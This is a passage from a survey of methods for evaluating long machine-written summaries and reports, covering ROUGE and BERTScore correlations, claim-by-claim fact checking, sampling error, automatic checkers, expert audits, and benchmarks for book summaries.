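| Faithfulness | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Readability | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

These are respectable figures, so the metrics can agree with human judgement in some conditions. Any correlation with faithfulness is surprising, because neither metric uses the source text and Koh and colleagues found none.

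The choice of systems is a likely explanation. The study compared only three programs, and they differed enormously:

| Program | BERTScore | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Summaries with invented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARThez | 69.7 | 1.30 | 1.80 | 48 of 50 |
| Open Assistant | 71.9 | 2.54 | 2.61 | 40 of 50 |
| ChatGPT | 75.3 | 3.87 | 4.50 | 19 of 50 |

In Rennard and colleagues' study, one program was the worst at everything and another was the best. A metric that responded only to informativeness would therefore also correlate with faithfulness, just as combining two groups produced a correlation in the invented example. This was less likely in Koh and colleagues' study, because the programs were more alike and the ones with the most relevant summaries often made more errors. Separate correlations for each program would have shown whether the metrics detected unfaithful summaries,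 but Rennard and colleagues report only combined ones.

High correlations for ROUGE also appear in Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization*. They tested five programs on 30 patents. The programs summarized each patent's abstract and its claims (the legal statements of what the invention covers), which the researchers considered its most important content. Graduate students in computing and engineering rated the summaries. At the system level, Kendall's τ was:

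| Metric | Accuracy | Coverage | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-2 and BERTScore | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant. Five programs make ten pairs, so a τ of 0.80 means that nine pairs were in the right order. Of the 120 ways to order five programs, five match the human order on at least nine pairs, so a random order would do this well about 4% of the time. Researchers usually also count equally strong results in the wrong direction, which raises the figure to 8%, above the usual limit of 5%. With so few programs, only a perfect match could have been significant.

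Even taken at face value, a τ of 0.60 can be consistent with a serious error in the ranking. People rated GPT-3.5 4.45 out of 5 on average for overall quality and XLNet, an older program, 2.47. But XLNet had the highest ROUGE-1 score, 0.52, compared with 0.43 for GPT-3.5. A developer who relied on ROUGE-1 would have ranked eight of the ten pairs of programs correctly but wrongly chosen XLNet as the best.

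Nguyen and colleagues also write that they focus on evaluation without references, which suggests that they compared the summaries with the patent text itself. If so, ROUGE would have given higher scores to programs that copied long passages, and the results are weak evidence of how it performs when used, as usual, with human-written references.

### Why the figures are uncertain

The results conflict partly because researchers use inconsistent methods. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic evaluation, notes that they test metrics on different tasks, use different correlation measures and rely on human judgements of varying quality. Three problems affect nearly all the figures above.

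Testing a metric on only a few systems gives an uncertain estimate of how well it agrees with people. With three systems, a random ranking has a one in six chance of matching the human ranking exactly. Even with the 16 systems in SummEval, Deutsch and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2's correlation with human judgement, which includes both no correlation and a very strong one.

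Deutsch and colleagues reduced some of this uncertainty by calculating ROUGE, which takes little computation, for all 11,490 articles in the test collection instead of only the 100 whose summaries people had judged. This narrowed the confidence intervals by an average of 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm. The remaining uncertainty comes largely from the human judgements, which are much more expensive to collect, though judging texts claim by claim can make them more precise.

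The newest models whose texts people rated in these studies date from about 2024, and many are older. Their failures included repeated sentences and invented content in nearly every summary, which are easier to detect than the errors of current models. *References Matter* found higher correlations on SummEval, whose systems predate large language models, than on GUMSum, which includes summaries by such models. This is what one would expect if metrics mainly detect large differences in quality, but the collections differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that better systems cause lower correlations.

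**Noisy human ratings.** If people's ratings are partly random, even a perfect metric will not match them exactly. A standard formula estimates the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the texts. If reliability is 0.5, a perfect metric would correlate with the ratings at only 0.71, and a metric with a true correlation of 0.40 would correlate at 0.28.

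Noise can therefore make a metric look worse than it is, but it doesn't explain most of the poor results. In Koh and colleagues' study, three people's ratings of relevance had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59. If we treat this as the reliability of one person's ratings, the average of three people's ratings would have a reliability of about 0.81. Correcting for the noise would raise ROUGE-1's correlation from 0.29 to about 0.32 for scientific papers, and from 0.53 to about 0.59 for government reports.

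A similar calculation gives an upper limit for agreement on pairwise preferences. Xu and colleagues estimate that two experts agree on 80% of pairs. If one answer in each pair is better and each expert independently picks it with the same probability, that probability must be about 89%, because 0.89² + 0.11² is approximately 0.80. A metric that always picked the better answer would then match one expert's choice about 89% of the time. ROUGE's 58% is far below this limit. However, the calculation assumes that every disagreement is a mistake, and there may be no single right choice when experts want different things from an answer.

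Noise matters more when two systems are close. Deutsch and colleagues simulated ranking the same systems twice from human judgements, each time using a different random sample of 100 articles. The two rankings had a τ of at most 0.80 to 0.85, so at least 8% to 10% of the pairs of systems changed order. These were probably the closest pairs, on which ROUGE also did worst.

### When to use the scores

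The evidence best supports using ROUGE and BERTScore to detect gross failures. In *SQuALITY*, a program called LED often repeated one long sentence. Its average ROUGE-1 score was 27.7, compared with 40.2 for BART, a difference a developer would have noticed at once. But ROUGE may miss even some gross failures. One passage of the paper describes the same repetition in summaries by PEGASUS, although another calls its output sensible. If PEGASUS did repeat itself, its ROUGE-1 score of 38.2 barely reflected the problem.

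The scores are also suitable for regression tests, which check whether a change to a system has broken something that used to work. None of these studies tested this use directly, but it requires less accuracy than comparing different systems, because a fall in the score is only a reason for the developer to check the output. The fall may be harmless, since a change that makes answers longer and more complete could lower both scores.

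ROUGE and BERTScore are a poor basis for choosing between two systems close in quality. Deutsch and colleagues recommend collecting human preferences between the systems being compared instead of rating a wide range of systems separately. The metrics are an even weaker basis for choosing between two individual texts, since their accuracy on long answers was often close to chance.

Finally, a high score is not evidence that a text is faithful to its source. In the French study, ChatGPT scored highest on both metrics, but people found invented content in 19 of its 50 summaries.

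## Checking a long text claim by claim

Unlike ROUGE and BERTScore, claim-by-claim checking compares a candidate with its source. An evaluator or a program splits the candidate into claims, checks whether the source supports each one, and reports the share that are supported.

Suppose a summary contains the sentence "In 1987 the committee, led by Ruiz, rejected the budget because of rising debt". It makes four claims:

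| Claim | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The committee rejected the budget | Agrees | 1 |
| The committee rejected the budget in 1987 | Agrees | 1 |
| Ruiz led the committee | Agrees | 1 |
| The committee rejected the budget because of rising debt | Gives a procedural dispute as the reason | 0 |

The sentence scores 0.75, and the table shows which part is wrong. Someone rating the whole summary from 1 to 5 would have to decide how much the false reason matters. Claim checking avoids that decision by giving every claim the same weight, which is also one of its main weaknesses.

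The idea goes back to the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004 to measure coverage. Evaluators divide several reference summaries into small units of content and weight each unit by the number of references that contain it. The candidate's score is the total weight of its units, divided by the highest total possible with that many units. For example, if a candidate's units weigh 4, 2 and 1, and the three heaviest units available weigh 4, 4 and 3, the candidate scores 7 / 11 = 0.64. The method accounts for importance, but it needs several references and doesn't check anything against the source. Later methods also use small units, but compare them with the source instead.

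### Agreement on whole summaries and on claims

Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers and found that 73% had no human evaluation of long summaries. In 37 of the other 44, evaluators judged each summary as a whole, while in only six they judged sentences or other small parts. The papers did not explain why they had chosen one method or the other. Thirty-three papers used several evaluators per summary, but only 12 reported how much the evaluators agreed, and only two released the raw judgements.

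The researchers then compared the two methods on the same 120 summaries, some written by people and the rest by programs. The summaries covered science fiction stories from SQuALITY and biomedical articles from PubMed. For whole-summary scores, the researchers reused Wang and colleagues' 1-to-100 ratings of the story summaries and collected new 1-to-5 ratings of the biomedical ones. For claim scores, they split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, and three people marked each piece as supported or unsupported.

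The table shows the average standard deviation of evaluators' scores for the same summary, with all scores converted to a 100-point scale. A lower figure means closer agreement.

| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Claim-by-claim scores |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with programs prevented from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |

A smaller spread in scores doesn't prove that evaluators agreed about the claims. If one evaluator marks two of 20 claims as false and another marks two different ones, both give the summary a score of 90 and the spread is zero, although they disagree about every error. Scores can also be close together because each is an average of many yes-or-no answers.

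Claim scores also gave more precise correlations with automatic metrics. On PubMed, the uncertainty in those correlations averaged 0.15 with claim scores and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings. This is better evidence that claim checking removed some real noise, because squeezing scores into a narrower range doesn't change a correlation. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order. On SQuALITY, however, different people made the two kinds of judgement, which may account for part of the large difference there.

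### Judging a sample of the claims

Claim checking takes a long time, so Krishna and colleagues tested whether people could judge only some of the claims. When each evaluator judged a random half, the scores ranked the summaries much as scores from the full set did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.78 to 0.89, but the standard deviation between evaluators rose by 30% to 40%. On PubMed, when evaluators judged 30% of the claims or fewer, the standard deviation was larger than when they rated whole summaries.

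The saving is smaller than it sounds because each evaluator received a different random half, so three people together covered about 88% of the claims (1 − 0.5³ = 0.875). The sampled judgements were also part of the full set the researchers compared them with, so τ would be roughly 0.5 or higher even if all the summaries were equally faithful and their scores differed only by luck. A single evaluator who judges half the claims would probably produce a less reliable ranking.

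For one long report, it is possible to calculate what a sample can show. With N claims in the report, n claims in the sample and a true share p of supported claims, the standard error of the sample's score is:

standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) )

If a report has 200 claims, 90% of them true, and an evaluator checks 40, the standard error of the sample's score is √(0.09/40 × 160/199) = 0.043, or about 4 percentage points. The score will usually fall between about 82% and 98%. Checking 40 claims is therefore enough to recognize a very unreliable report, but it is a poor way to compare two good ones. If 90% of one report's claims are true and 95% of another's, the worse report will score at least as high as the better one in roughly a quarter of comparisons.

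Samples are much worse at finding rare errors. Suppose only two of the 200 claims are false. The probability that a sample of 40 misses both is:

160/200 × 159/199 = 0.64

The evaluator would report a perfect score 64% of the time. They would have to check 155 claims to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the two errors, and 195 to have the same chance of including both. Somebody who needs to know whether a medical report contains a dangerous mistake therefore has to check nearly all of it.

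Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that checking only a sample of claims may miss problems in summaries with few errors, though they found plenty of errors in the summaries they tested in 2023. This limitation matters more as systems improve and errors become rarer. Evaluators can find more errors for the same effort by choosing claims that look important or doubtful, but they can't then use the sample's error rate to estimate the error rate of the whole report.

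### Finding the evidence

Evaluators also have to find the relevant passage in the source, and highlighting it for them might help. Krishna and colleagues tested eight programs that match claims with source sentences. The best, SuperPAL, included the right sentence in its top three matches 61% of the time.

They then planted errors, such as wrong names or added negations, in 50 claims from human-written story summaries and left another 50 unchanged. Evaluators checked the claims with no highlights, with SuperPAL's highlights, or with passages that the researchers had chosen by hand:

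| Highlights | Accuracy | Agreement (Fleiss's kappa) | Median time per claim | Median time, first five claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| SuperPAL | 92% | 0.64 | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

Even highlights chosen by hand didn't improve accuracy. They saved time at first, but the advantage disappeared as evaluators got to know the story. In a questionnaire, four of five evaluators said that highlights were only sometimes useful, mainly when a summary was mostly correct or copied its wording from the source. Unsupported claims were the hardest, because no passage can show that something is missing. Evaluators had to search the whole source before they could mark such a claim as wrong.

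Nearly all of them thought it necessary to read the full source first. This is feasible for a 5,000-word story but less so for a novel. Checking 200 claims at 41 seconds each would add 2.3 hours to the reading time.

### What counts as one claim

Scores also depend on how the text is split into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) compares several programs that do this automatically. From the same roughly 6,500 sentences, SAFE extracted 24,185 claims and VeriScore 7,475. SAFE found claims in 98.7% of the sentences and VeriScore in 40.4%, because VeriScore leaves out statements it classes as unverifiable.

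These choices can change a score even when nobody disagrees about the facts. If one sentence makes four true claims and another makes a single false one, the text scores 50% by sentence and 80% by claim. A writer can also raise the score by adding obvious statements. Some evaluations reject a whole sentence if any part of it is wrong. If a sentence makes four claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the sentence will pass only about 81% of the time. It makes little sense to compare scores from evaluations that split texts differently.

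Each claim also has to be understandable by itself, because "he resigned the next year" is impossible to check without knowing who resigned and when. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a current procedure in which a language model does the following:

1. It splits each sentence into claims.
2. It replaces pronouns and completes partial names.
3. It restores missing relations of time, cause and comparison.
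4. It adds any other context that the claim takes for granted.
5. It revises the claim so that somebody can check it objectively.

Language models now make few outright mistakes when extracting claims from a text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misrepresented the answer, and 13 needed more context to make sense.

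It is hard to choose how finely to split a text into claims. In its error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a statement with several parts was left whole, the checker often accepted it on evidence for only some of them. But splitting everything finely can also introduce errors, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes the evidence on whether splitting helps as mixed. One compromise is to split only complicated sentences. *ElementCheck* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to rate how much a sentence would benefit from being split.

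### Automatic claim checking

Language models can both split a text into claims and check them. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023). FActScore splits a text into "atomic facts", checks each one against a trusted source, such as a person's Wikipedia page, and reports the share that the source supports.

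SAFE, from 2024, searches Google for evidence on each claim instead of relying on a fixed source. It also tries to account for omissions by setting a target number of supported claims, K:

recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

If K is 80, an answer with 40 supported claims has a recall of 0.5. VeriScore, also from 2024, uses the same formula but counts only claims it classifies as verifiable.

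This discourages very short answers, but any 40 true claims score the same, whether or not they answer the question. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) also objects to basing K on the number of claims that models typically produce. How much a good answer should contain depends on the question and on how much detail the reader wants.

Newer programs change the checking step. In *MAD-Fact* (2025), for example, several language models with different roles debate each claim before reaching a verdict.

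### A stress test on long documents

A good checker should give a faithful summary and a reworded version of it about the same score. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six automatic metrics for this on summaries of science fiction stories, European court judgments and groups of computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways meant to preserve its facts.

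The metrics worked sentence by sentence. For each sentence in a summary, a program found the most similar sentences in the source and added some of their neighbours. The metric scored the summary sentence against each of these passages and kept the highest score, and the program then averaged the scores of all the sentences. The exception was MiniCheck, which can process longer texts and received the whole source. The table shows results for the court judgments:

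| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Rewritten with negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Paraphrasing barely changed the scores from MiniCheck and UniEval, but it lowered those from AlignScore by more than a quarter. A developer using AlignScore could easily mistake a change of style for a loss of accuracy.

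The sharp falls in MiniCheck and UniEval in the last column are probably appropriate, because many of the rewritten statements were not equivalent to the originals. Mujahid and colleagues instead treat the falls as a failure to recognize equivalent statements. In one of the paper's examples, a summary says that certain programs "learn from observations of fluid dynamics", and the rewritten version says they do "not learn" from such observations. When the researchers used another model to look for contradictions, it flagged 54% to 68% of the sentences in these rewrites, compared with at most about 5% for any other kind of rewrite. AlignScore is more concerning because it rose slightly for the negated story summaries, from 0.18 to 0.20.

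Some metrics gave low scores to summaries of long sources even when the summaries hadn't been reworded. People who had read the stories wrote the original story summaries, yet these averaged only 0.56 on MiniCheck and 0.13 on SummaC-ZS. One likely reason for SummaC-ZS's score is that it compares each sentence with only a few short passages, while a sentence about the plot may draw on events from many pages. This doesn't explain MiniCheck's score, because MiniCheck had access to the whole story. In the court judgments, adding the two sentences on either side of a retrieved sentence raised AlignScore's average from 0.36 to 0.64. Most metrics also gave lower scores to general statements that resembled many parts of a story or judgment. The study had no human judgements of these summaries, so it can't show how many of the low scores were mistakes.

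### Importance

An average gives a trivial detail the same weight as the main conclusion. Wanner and colleagues measured the effect with answers to 6,733 questions. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, then made one version without the most important fact and another with that fact changed. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the second version changed "Apache" to "Sioux" in the opening sentence.

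| Score | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, open-ended questions | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| FActScore, questions with one answer | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Share of vital claims supported, questions with one answer | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |

Removing the answer to the question from a response made no real difference to FActScore. Replacing it with a false one lowered the score by about 6 points. This is close to the expected drop of about 4.5 points for one false claim, since the responses contained about 22 claims on average. In a report with 200 claims, one false claim would lower the score by half a point.

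The variant in the last row of the table uses a model to pick out the claims vital to answering the question and averages only those. Its score reacted much more strongly to a false answer. Wanner and colleagues also tried flagging any answer with at least one unsupported vital claim. This caught 90% of the falsified answers to questions with one answer, but it also flagged 45% of the originals. Some of those originals may have contained real errors, but a warning on nearly half of ordinary answers isn't very useful.

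Importance is also harder to define for a long report than for a question with one answer. Krishna and colleagues point out that it varies between fields and readers. A doctor may care most about the dose in a trial summary, and an investor about the size of the market.

### Omissions

Because the claims come from the candidate, a summary with only three correct but minor facts scores 100%. To detect omissions, an evaluator needs a separate list of what the text should contain. Rubrics for whole reports also use such a list.

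Jafari and colleagues build such a list automatically. Their program retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them, and has a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. It combines the two ratings into a weight and calculates:

weighted recall = total weight of the facts covered / total weight of all the facts

Suppose the list has three facts with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and an answer covers only the last two. Its ordinary recall is 2/3, or 0.67, but its weighted recall is 0.75/1.75, or 0.43, because it omits the most important fact.

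The list's accuracy depends on the documents used to check the claims. On biographies, the retrieved documents supported only 6% to 14% of the claims made by the six language models that Jafari and colleagues tested. In the study by Wanner and colleagues, FActScore was above 80% on open-ended questions, which included biographies. Different models and questions may explain part of this gap, but most of the rejected claims were unsupported by the retrieved documents rather than contradicted by them. Many were probably true but not mentioned in those documents.

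*EVA-Score* (2024) checks a candidate text against a human-written summary. It extracts facts from both and looks for matches in both directions, so an omission lowers the score as much as an unsupported addition. Its Pearson correlation with human scores for individual texts was 0.71, compared with 0.53 for BERTScore and 0.31 for ROUGE-1. It also ranked the systems exactly as people did, but the paper's other system-level figures are consistent with a comparison of only four systems, which a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of getting right. The human scores came from people who listed and matched facts in much the same way as the program, so the study tests how well *EVA-Score* reproduces that procedure more than whether the procedure measures quality.

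### Errors between claims

Some errors arise only when claims are read together. Suppose a report says that a trial enrolled 2,000 patients and, in the next sentence, that the drug halved pain. The source may support both statements, but if the drug worked only in a group of 40 patients, the report is misleading. *SoK* notes more generally that a true statement can mislead when readers infer more from it than the evidence supports. Splitting a text into separate claims may remove the connection that created the false impression.

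*When Verification Fails* (2026) describes a way to write test claims that combine facts incorrectly, for example by applying a trial's result to the wrong group of patients. The instructions forbid changing any observed fact, and checking a single number or sentence should not be enough to find the error.

Restoring relations of time and cause when splitting a text helps preserve connections inside a sentence. *EVA-Score* also adds relations between people, places and events that appear in different sentences. Neither method covers a whole argument. If page 3 and page 30 of a report contradict each other but each follows a different source, a checker could mark both claims as supported. Shuffling all the sentences of a report could also leave its score unchanged, provided each claim still made sense alone, because an average doesn't depend on order.

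### Experts checking research reports

Claim checking works only if people or programs can tell whether a claim is true. Krishna and colleagues' evaluators were right 93% of the time, but they were checking one short story with simple planted errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) gave experts the much harder task of checking claims in machine-written research reports against the scientific literature.

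The experts were doctoral students in fields such as public health and control theory, and each had published research on the topics they chose. Each expert wrote questions about those topics, had three AI research systems answer them, and picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The main test set has 15 reports, which implies only five experts. They checked about 40 claims per report. The selection favoured claims that were central to the report or that an automatic checker had doubted.

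To measure accuracy, the researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the 621 in the test set. They created 120 of these by planting an error in a real sentence. In one, they swapped two citations, so that each paper got credit for the other's finding. In another, they changed the number of resistance genes from about one per 1,000 bacteria to one per 300. In a third, they changed persistence from one of several factors behind students' listening scores to the main one. The other 23 were narrow claims that their cited sources clearly supported. The experts knew that the set contained hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay.

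Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, while rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. If the score counts only whether a claim is supported, as it does for the automatic checkers in the study, the experts got 56 claims wrong. At most 23 of those could be true claims that they rejected, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors.

The experts' 40% error rate on the hidden claims can't be assumed to hold for a normal report, because most of the hidden claims contained subtle errors, unlike most real claims. Experts eventually judged 27% of the other claims in the test set to be unsupported, which probably still overstates the error rate of whole reports because the researchers deliberately selected doubtful claims.

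### Auditing a machine's corrections

The researchers then had the experts audit a language model's verdicts instead of checking claims on their own. The model, which could search the web, checked each claim and wrote a verdict with reasons and evidence. When the verdict differed from the current label, the expert compared the two explanations and changed the label if the model's was better. The next round started from the revised labels and used a stronger checker.

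| Round | Checker | Claims needing expert work | Expert accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

The three audit rounds took about a third of the experts' total time. A model can search dozens of papers for each claim, and judging the evidence it finds is easier for a person than finding it alone.

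But the experts also saw the same claims again in each round, and no control group rechecked them without the model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the model's evidence. Most of the hidden claims were false, so any change that made experts more suspicious would have raised their accuracy, even if it also led them to reject more true claims in ordinary reports.

The audited labels were then used to test automatic checkers. With GPT-4.1, SAFE and VeriScore agreed with the labels on just 55.9% and 52.5% of claims, mostly because they rejected well over half of the claims that the experts considered supported. Both rely on short excerpts from search results, but a technical claim may depend on details deep inside a paper. DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues designed to query whole documents, reached 83.4%. However, it had an advantage because its proposals had helped shape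 the labels in the last two audit rounds.

### Deference to a persuasive machine

An auditor may accept a correction because it is right or because it sounds convincing. Huang and colleagues tried to prevent blind trust by telling experts that both they and the model made mistakes. They also report how experts responded on the hidden claims. The percentages match the first audit round, and converting them to counts gives:

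| Before the audit | Number of claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and model both right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert wrong, model right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, model wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Expert and model both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts were right about 115 of the 143 claims, which is better than either they or the model had managed alone. If they had simply deferred to the model on every claim, they would have been right about 104, or 73%. They resisted the model's mistakes in 19 of 23 cases and adopted its correct verdicts in 32 of 40.

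However, 23 cases are too few to measure how easily a model can mislead an expert. The model persuaded experts to abandon a correct answer in four of them (17%), and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 37%. The breakdown also covers only the weakest of the three checkers. A stronger checker makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes may be better argued and harder to spot.

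Other evidence suggests that people defer more when they are less sure of the subject. In Huang and colleagues' pilot study, a second annotator from a slightly different field often deferred to the first. Hwang and colleagues' experts also rarely kept their own answer after seeing a model's judgement of whether a passage was relevant. Relevance is partly subjective, so deferring may have seemed harmless, whereas the claims in the audit had evidence that the experts could check.

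Auditing also can't correct a mistake that the expert and the model share. Experts reviewed the claims on which the model disagreed with them, so they had no reason to recheck a false claim that both had accepted. All 16 claims that both had got wrong stayed wrong in that round. Later checkers exposed some of the remaining errors, but 13 of the 143 hidden claims were still wrong at the end.

The researchers plan to let models audit most future changes to the labels and to bring experts back once more than 5% of the verdicts have changed. This saves a great deal of work, but it makes undetected deference more harmful, because the models would build on labels that experts may have accepted too easily. One could test this directly by giving experts deliberately false corrections, with well-written reasons and real but irrelevant citations, and counting how many they accept.

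## Judging summaries of books the evaluator has not read

To check a summary claim by claim, an evaluator has to know the source or be able to search it. A 100,000-word novel takes more than 13 hours to read at the 125 words a minute that Costa-jussà and colleagues assumed. To avoid paying evaluators to read whole books, researchers have hired people who had already read the book, asked only about qualities that don't depend on the book, or split the book into parts short enough to check.

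### Readers who already know the book

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who said they had read recent English-language books. The researchers bought 26 of these books, all published in 2023 or 2024 and averaging 121,000 tokens (about 90,000 words). Five language models summarized each book, and GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims.

Each reader judged all five summaries of a book, in random order. They marked every claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence from the book, which they could consult throughout. They also commented on each summary as a whole. The work took about 11 hours and cost $200 per book. The five summaries contained about 121 claims in total, so each claim took more than five minutes on average. In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, the median for claims about short stories was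 41 seconds. Finding quotations and writing comments probably account for some of the difference. Reading the book first would have added about 12 hours.

Readers marked 91% of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries as faithful, compared with 69% to 78% for the other models. These models are now old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest.

Of the 205 unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues classified, 39% misdescribed the state of a character or relationship and 32% misdescribed an event. Half needed indirect reasoning to refute. For example, one summary said that a character's mother discovers the theft of a manuscript and confronts the thief. The reader rejected the claim because the confrontation never happens, but no single passage proves it false. True claims could also be hard to document. One reader knew at once whether a claim about a theme was right but struggled to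 find a quotation that proved it.

The total cost of $5,200 implies one paid reader per book, so most of the labels depend on one person's understanding of the novel. The method also works only for books that enough people have chosen to read. It would help little with a government report or the dozens of papers that a machine-written survey covers.

### Omissions and endings

People who know a book can also notice what a summary leaves out. Readers complained about omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and in 65% to 85% of the other models'. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of summaries left out key events. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left out a crucial character in 23% of their summaries. These figures are minimums because readers mentioned omissions in free comments and did not list every one.

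Readers also noticed that some summaries spent too long on the end of the book and neglected the beginning. This was most common with the two models that could take in 100,000 tokens or more at once. It affected at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries (about five) and 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's (about two). With so few summaries, the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

### Automatic checks against the whole book

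Kim and colleagues then tested whether a language model could replace the readers. They used 723 claims about seven of the shorter books, of which readers had marked 69 as unfaithful, and varied the evidence that the model received:

| Evidence | Model | F1 on true claims | F1 on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.305 | 0.167 |
| Quotations chosen by readers | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.675 | 0.259 |
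| Five passages found by a search program | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.779 | 0.249 |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.932 | 0.386 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.955 | 0.582 |

Here, precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the model flags. If precision and recall were equal, Claude 3 Opus's F1 of 0.582 would mean that it caught about 40 of the 69 false claims and wrongly flagged about 29 true ones.

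The high scores on true claims are misleading, because a program that accepted every claim would score 0.950 on them, almost the same as Claude 3 Opus. One that rejected every claim would score 0.174 on the false ones, slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo did without any evidence.

Giving a newer model the whole book doesn't guarantee a better result. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) generated new summaries of 22 of the books and extracted 734 claims. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from 2025, caught 17.7% of the claims that the book did not fully support, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, caught 31.2%.

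*LongNovel* (2026) tests more recent models on a related task. The model receives a long stretch of a novel and a summary of it, and must decide whether the summary contains invented or distorted content. Half of the summaries do. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad summaries rejected and the share of good ones accepted. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | About 16,000 tokens | About 100,000 tokens |
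|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 67% |

*LongNovel* reports that performance generally declines with length, although the best model's performance did not. The 95% confidence intervals at the greatest length are wide (75% to 90% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 65% to 82% for GPT-5.2) because there were only 100 summaries at that length. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

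These percentages are not comparable to an F1 of 0.582. False claims are rare in *FABLES*, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms relative to the number of errors caught. A checker that correctly judged 83% of true claims and 83% of false ones would have an F1 of only 0.48 on the false claims in *FABLES*. *LongNovel* also judges whole summaries, and in many of the bad ones the errors were deliberately inserted using a model.

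Training on the benchmark's own examples raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 48% to 76% on the longest texts. The model may have become better at checking novels, or it may have learned patterns in how the researchers' programs insert errors. Testing it on the claims from *FABLES* would help show which.

A checker can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) tries to limit this with the NoCha benchmark, which has 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims about recent novels. One claim in each pair is true and the other is false, and a model gets credit only if it labels both correctly. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. In one pair, the claims differ on whether a character can work out what kind of portal a "reagents key" opens. The claim that she can is false, because the "key" is a cure for poisoning.

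*One Thousand and One Pairs* found that models did much better when a single sentence settled the question than when they had to reason about the whole book, and that their explanations were often inaccurate even when their labels were correct. *PRELUDE* (2025) found a similar problem when models had to judge whether an invented backstory for a character was consistent with the novel. The best system trailed people by more than 15% on answers alone, and models trailed by more than 30% when the reasoning also had to be sound. A plausible explanation from a model used as a checker is therefore not proof that its verdict is right.

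### Judging coherence without the source

Evaluators who have not read a book can still judge whether a summary of it makes sense. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarize 100 recent books, averaging 190,000 tokens, in two ways. In the merging method, GPT-4 summarized sections separately and then combined the summaries. In the updating method, it revised a single summary as it went through the book in order.

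Four experienced proofreaders each read the summaries of 25 books. They highlighted anything confusing and wrote a question about it, which took about 30 minutes and cost $15 per summary. The researchers sorted the resulting 1,193 annotations into eight types. The last two columns show errors per 100 sentences:

| Problem | Example of a question | Updating | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail about a person or thing | "Who is this mysterious man?" | 7.30 | 3.71 |
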